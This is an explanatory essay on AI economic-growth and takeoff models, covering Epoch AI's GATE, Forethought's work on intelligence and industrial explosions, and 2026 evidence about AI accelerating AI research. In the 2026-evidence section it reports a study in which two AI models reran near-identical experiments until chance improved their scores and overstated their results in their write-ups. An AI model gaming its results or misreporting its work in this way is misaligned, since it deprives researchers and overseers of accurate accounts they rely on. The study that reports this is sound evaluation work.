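GATE omits the feedback loop between output and ideas, which Epoch called the strongest argument for explosive growth in its summary of the 2023 review. Total factor productivity stays constant in the model, and output grows because there are more digital workers and machines. GATE is thus closer to the review's arguments about cheap AI workers and rapid automation.

Epoch gives a practical reason for holding TFP constant. If AI could improve all technology, many settings would produce growth so fast that consumption became infinite in finite time. A planner who has to add up the value of consumption over many decades cannot easily compare plans that lead to infinite consumption. With TFP held constant, the growth rate tends to level off once AI can do everything, because the economy then settles into the steady s × A growth of Davidson's simple model. This levelling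 off follows from the assumption, so it is not evidence that growth would stop accelerating. Epoch still describes TFP as constant in GATE's documentation and says that future versions will try to model it more realistically.

The omission makes growth too slow, but Epoch also makes it too fast by assuming that AI without a body can replace people in every task, including physical work, at no cost beyond computation. Building the necessary robots would take time and money, and the planner would have less reason to hurry if chips would sit idle until the robots were ready. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, competition between AI companies, and new tasks that people might take up as AI takes over old ones.

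### What it predicts

Epoch AI reports that in its GATE model, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, around fifty times its level in early 2025. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy usually builds up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, growth is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%, so only some runs of the model produce explosive growth.

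GATE's default run immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch calls this unrealistic and links it to the model's limitations, including its lack of robots. Epoch recommends GATE for studying general patterns and does not treat the numbers as its own forecasts.

Actual investment has risen quickly, though nowhere near that far. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of spending on computing, about 0.2% of world output. By late 2026, Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, just under 1% of world output. A fivefold rise in about two years fits GATE's prediction that investors will spend heavily before most of the benefits arrive, but it fits the wake-up that Davidson assumed equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer one model to the other. It does count against the default planner, who would have spent about twenty times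 as much from the beginning.

### Two reviews

Epoch asked the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to review GATE, and published their comments. Golub thought it was an important advance to distinguish software progress, which improves all chips, from hardware progress, which improves only new ones. His main criticism was that GATE keeps ρ fixed. An AI system that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and a fixed ρ cannot represent that shift. Epoch accepts this in its paper and cites the research Golub recommended.

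Golub also disliked the idea of accumulating digital workers, since firms can switch copies of an AI model on and off as needed. He thinks an economy instead accumulates algorithms and the machines that run them. Epoch defends the term as a metaphor that keeps the model simple, and says other ways of modelling AI would give similar predictions. Golub's proposal to add taxes and subsidies could change the results more, because investment drives the whole model and the planner faces neither.

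Greenblatt thought GATE had a better account than Davidson's takeoff model of how AI earnings pay for new chip factories, but he struggled to see what else it added. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation, and he could not tell which settings caused the difference.

At least two of GATE's default settings probably contribute. Epoch took its requirement for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's 2020 report, but counts improvements in algorithms only from 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, GATE's requirement is about 2.4 orders of magnitude stricter than the same number was in 2020. The default returns to software research are also lower. Epoch starts from 1.25, the same figure as Davidson's, but assumes that extra money buys proportionally much less extra research, so the return measured against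 spending is only about 0.44.

Greenblatt's most serious objection was that Epoch had made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman AI. He asked how GATE allowed for AI systems that become faster and better at research, or that find new ways to build chip factories. The only input to research in GATE's equations is the amount of money spent, with no separate term for AI researchers. Epoch argues that total spending is a reasonable measure when AI does more of the research. Users can raise the returns on that spending by hand, but they cannot make the returns rise during a run as AI improves. In GATE, AI speeds up AI research mainly by making the economy richer, whereas in the FTM it also takes over research tasks directly.

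## Forethought on the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

The FTM and GATE each simulate software, chips and the wider economy together. At Forethought, where Davidson now works, he and several co-authors asked which of these could speed up without the others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses "intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems are improving AI, and describes three feedback loops that could cause one.

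In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and anything else that makes AI better without more computation. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories to make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
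|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Building chip factories (years) | 80% | 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. If the software feedback loop is strong enough alone, it leads to a software intelligence explosion. An AI-technology intelligence explosion also requires better chips, and a full-stack intelligence explosion requires more chip factories as well. The estimated chance that progress accelerates rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% when chip production is included. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages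 don't account for regulation or conflict.

The software feedback loop is therefore the fastest but the least likely to produce an intelligence explosion. Forethought considers it plausible that software will improve about a thousandfold very quickly and then stall, with progress picking up again only when better chips and new factories arrive. A single figure for takeoff speed, like the three years in Davidson's 2023 report, cannot describe that path.

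### Why r has to exceed 1

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Davidson put r at 1.25 in 2023. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth centred Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* on r. The paper argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research.

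Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are now twice as many researchers to do it. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more research than the one before, but a workforce twice as large finishes it in 13% less time. If the first doubling took 100 days, the second would take 87 and the eleventh 25. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the eleventh would take about 566 days, again starting from 100.

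In practice, researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and compete for chips. To allow for this, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, multiplies the exponent by a number p, which has a median of 0.3. Each doubling at r = 1.25 then takes only 4% less time than the last. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but much more slowly.

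### Estimates of r, speed and size

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They double this to 2.8, because a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

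Three adjustments then lower the estimate. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which would not happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed (3). Some past gains came from finding algorithms suited to ever larger computers (1.7). Returns to research will also have worsened by the time AI takes over the work (1.2).

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of nearly 60% that r exceeds 1. But the median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the median would be almost exactly 1.

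Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Progress would then accelerate or slow down depending on r, until software approached its limits. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

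The first of these results does not require a high r. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software progress at eight times its old pace would produce four years of overall progress in a year even if r were 1. Ten years of progress in one would usually require r to stay high and software to be far from its limits. They put those limits 6 to 16 OOMs beyond the first AI able to automate AI research, whereas GATE allows four OOMs by default. They reason that such AI might take 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, and that human learning is far from optimal. The largest efficiency gain they could find in Epoch's data was about two OOMs, so most of this range is guesswork.

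### Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop it

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays the same. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and computation substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1. With equal weight on each, a hundred times as much labour raises total research input tenfold, and adding labour can keep raising it without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, research input has a ceiling. At two thirds, the value Davidson had used for tasks across the economy, even unlimited AI labour would raise it only fourfold. At five sixths, the ceiling is 32-fold.

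Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, expected more from broad automation of the economy than from automated research. Forethought notes that they doubted a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Broad automation has an advantage if chips are the bottleneck, because a richer economy can buy more of them. Davidson's full-stack explosion also relies on producing more chips, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far software can advance before chip production grows.

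Davidson and Houlden expect several orders of magnitude. They cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them by only 40%. A large AI workforce could also choose its experiments better, run them at smaller scale and waste less computation on bugs. But these researchers were guessing about conditions they had never worked in, and cutting computation tenfold is a much milder change than multiplying research labour by 900.

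### What the 2026 evidence says about r

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Evidence that covers only one side of this fraction cannot settle its value.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both overstated their results in their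 write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the published method came closer but still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though improving very quickly. Their study covers a single research problem and offers evidence about when the software loop might close, but it does not estimate r, which concerns what happens afterwards.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 of its models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. On a logarithmic measure, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

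Something clearly sped up, but loss falls when developers use more computation or find better algorithms, and the figures don't measure research effort. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the speed-up could have happened without any contribution from AI, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of human research and a delayed increase in computation arrived together. Loss can also miss software progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

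Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closer to testing the feedback loop. It drew on confidential information from Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The value of r determines whether it would compound on a fixed stock of chips.

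The cause of the doubling is also disputed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the pace of progress at OpenAI doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's faster progress, which began in late 2025, could be the same gain arriving later.

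Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the study as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Progress roughly doubled even though training computation did not grow faster. This result counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless computation also grows faster. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that computation would limit progress to several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

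Davidson wants AI companies to publish how much more efficient their new algorithms are when tested at the previous year's scale. Published alongside the growth of a company's research effort, this figure would be much better evidence about r than outsiders now have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with three times the previous year's computation, and that the old algorithms would have needed ten times the previous year's computation to match it. The new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But some algorithms work better at larger scales, so a test at the previous year's scale might show that the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient, which would lower the estimate of r by about a quarter.

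### From robots to more robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) extends the chip production loop to the whole physical economy. It returns to the 2021 scenario of robots that can do any job, which GATE left out by assuming that AI could do physical work without a body. Davidson and Hadshar ask how long the stock of robots and other machines would take to double, rather than forecasting gross world product.

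Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. AI can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

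The first stage therefore uses people. Workers could wear cameras and microphones while AI advised them, coordinated their work and reorganised their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from bringing average workers closer to the best, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. These multiply to twelve, which they round to ten. That seems high unless the number of machines also grows. If machines account for 40% of the return to production, as in the 2021 report, the two twofold gains quadruple effective labour but raise output only about 2.3 times. With the threefold gain from better-run firms, the total is about seven.

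In the second stage, robots replace manual workers and the system can reproduce itself. Many kinds of machine in many factories would make one another's parts, so no single robot needs to build a copy of itself. Humanoid robots would probably matter most at the beginning, because existing equipment is built for human bodies. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things such as bacteria can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to absorb material.

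### How fast the first doublings would be

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first robot doublings would take about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling of the world's robots. Their preferred method compares the value factories produce with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with buildings and machines worth $5.4 trillion, so factories would take roughly two years to produce that much value. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. They think the savings from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of labour.

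This is the growth rate from Davidson's 2021 report, s × A, in physical form. Manufacturing's A is about 0.48, and the two-year figure assumes that factories reinvest everything they make (s = 1). At a more ordinary investment rate of 20%, growth would be about 10% a year and doubling would take seven years. For growth to reach 30% at that investment rate, AI would have to make this capital about three times as productive. The stock of robots could therefore double very quickly even as the whole economy grows much more slowly, at least while most output goes to other things.

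The second method starts from the wage a robot could earn. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of building the factory, because factories normally spread their construction costs over many years. Rapid growth would require new factories long before the old ones had paid for themselves, and factories usually take one to two years to build. After allowing for these costs and delays, and for cheaper AI labour, "The Industrial Explosion" again estimates about a year. Elsewhere, its appendix gives "a few years", which fits the two-year doublings of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars at least as well.

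### Acceleration and the fastest possible speed

If robot technology stayed the same, the time it takes for the number of robots to double would stay the same too. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production rises. Across the whole economy, cumulative production has to double about three times for costs to halve, though in chemicals the figure ranges from one doubling to ten. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

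Starting from 100,000 fully capable robots, fifteen doublings would bring the total to 3.3 billion, close to the size of the human workforce. If each doubling took a year, this would take fifteen years. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, it would take about six years, and the last three doublings would take around three weeks each.

The authors use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in about a day under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, so the authors take them as evidence that fairly complex machines might also reproduce within days or weeks. The analogy is imperfect because an industrial system also has to reproduce every tool it uses, including chip factories.

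The authors also check whether robots would fill the Earth before their numbers could double this fast. If each robot used as much energy as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 of them, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. Extending the cost trends over that range gives doubling times of a few days on the slow assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fast one. The last figure is implausibly short, which shows that the extrapolation is unreliable over so large a range.

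A larger problem, which the authors mention as a caveat, is that robots also need mines, power stations and factories. These already exist in large numbers and cannot grow a billionfold. The authors estimate that world energy use could grow by three to four OOMs. If the whole industrial base grew by that much from an initial doubling time of one year, the doubling time would fall to between two and a half and five weeks under the middle cost trend, and to two or three months under the slow one. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but these doubling times are much longer than the few hours in the original calculation.

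### Energy, materials, building time and permission

Energy sets the firmest limit. As in GATE, waste heat would eventually cap growth on Earth, though only after a large expansion.

Davidson and Hadshar think materials are less likely to stop growth. Past shortages led to substitutes, more efficient use and better mining, and the human body shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But those adjustments happened while the world economy grew by a few percent a year, so they are weak evidence that mines could keep up with demand that doubled every year.

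Building time matters most at the start, though some companies have finished ambitious factories in under a year, and the economy could at first convert existing factories instead of building new ones. Once there were no more factories to convert, the economy could not double much faster than it could build the slowest essential plant. Forethought expects technology to have improved by then, which is possible, but the improvement would have to come before the convertible factories ran out.

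Regulation could slow every stage, and Davidson and Hadshar don't describe any of them as inevitable. Factories are also much harder to hide than software research. But as with growth in general, one willing country might be enough. Davidson and colleagues say China and the Gulf states could expand industry quickly, and suggest that authoritarian governments might sustain higher savings rates, which would raise s in the growth formula.

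Davidson and MacAskill discussed this possibility in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They considered whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one, and whether a leader could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They suggested that having twice a rival's GDP might amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also made a case for weekly doubling times and discussed how natural resources might limit them.

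In the same conversation, they argued that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, twice as many robots, with twice as many factories and enough raw materials, can build twice as many new robots even if nobody has a new idea. Growth then continues at a steady rate, and any improvement in robot technology makes it accelerate. In software, a second copy of an algorithm adds nothing, so all progress has to come from new ideas, and the difficulty of finding them may grow faster than the number of AI researchers. This is why Davidson and colleagues give the chip production loop an 80% chance of accelerating and the software loop only 50%. Scarce resources could still make the case for industry the weaker one, if each new robot took more work to supply with metal and energy than the last.
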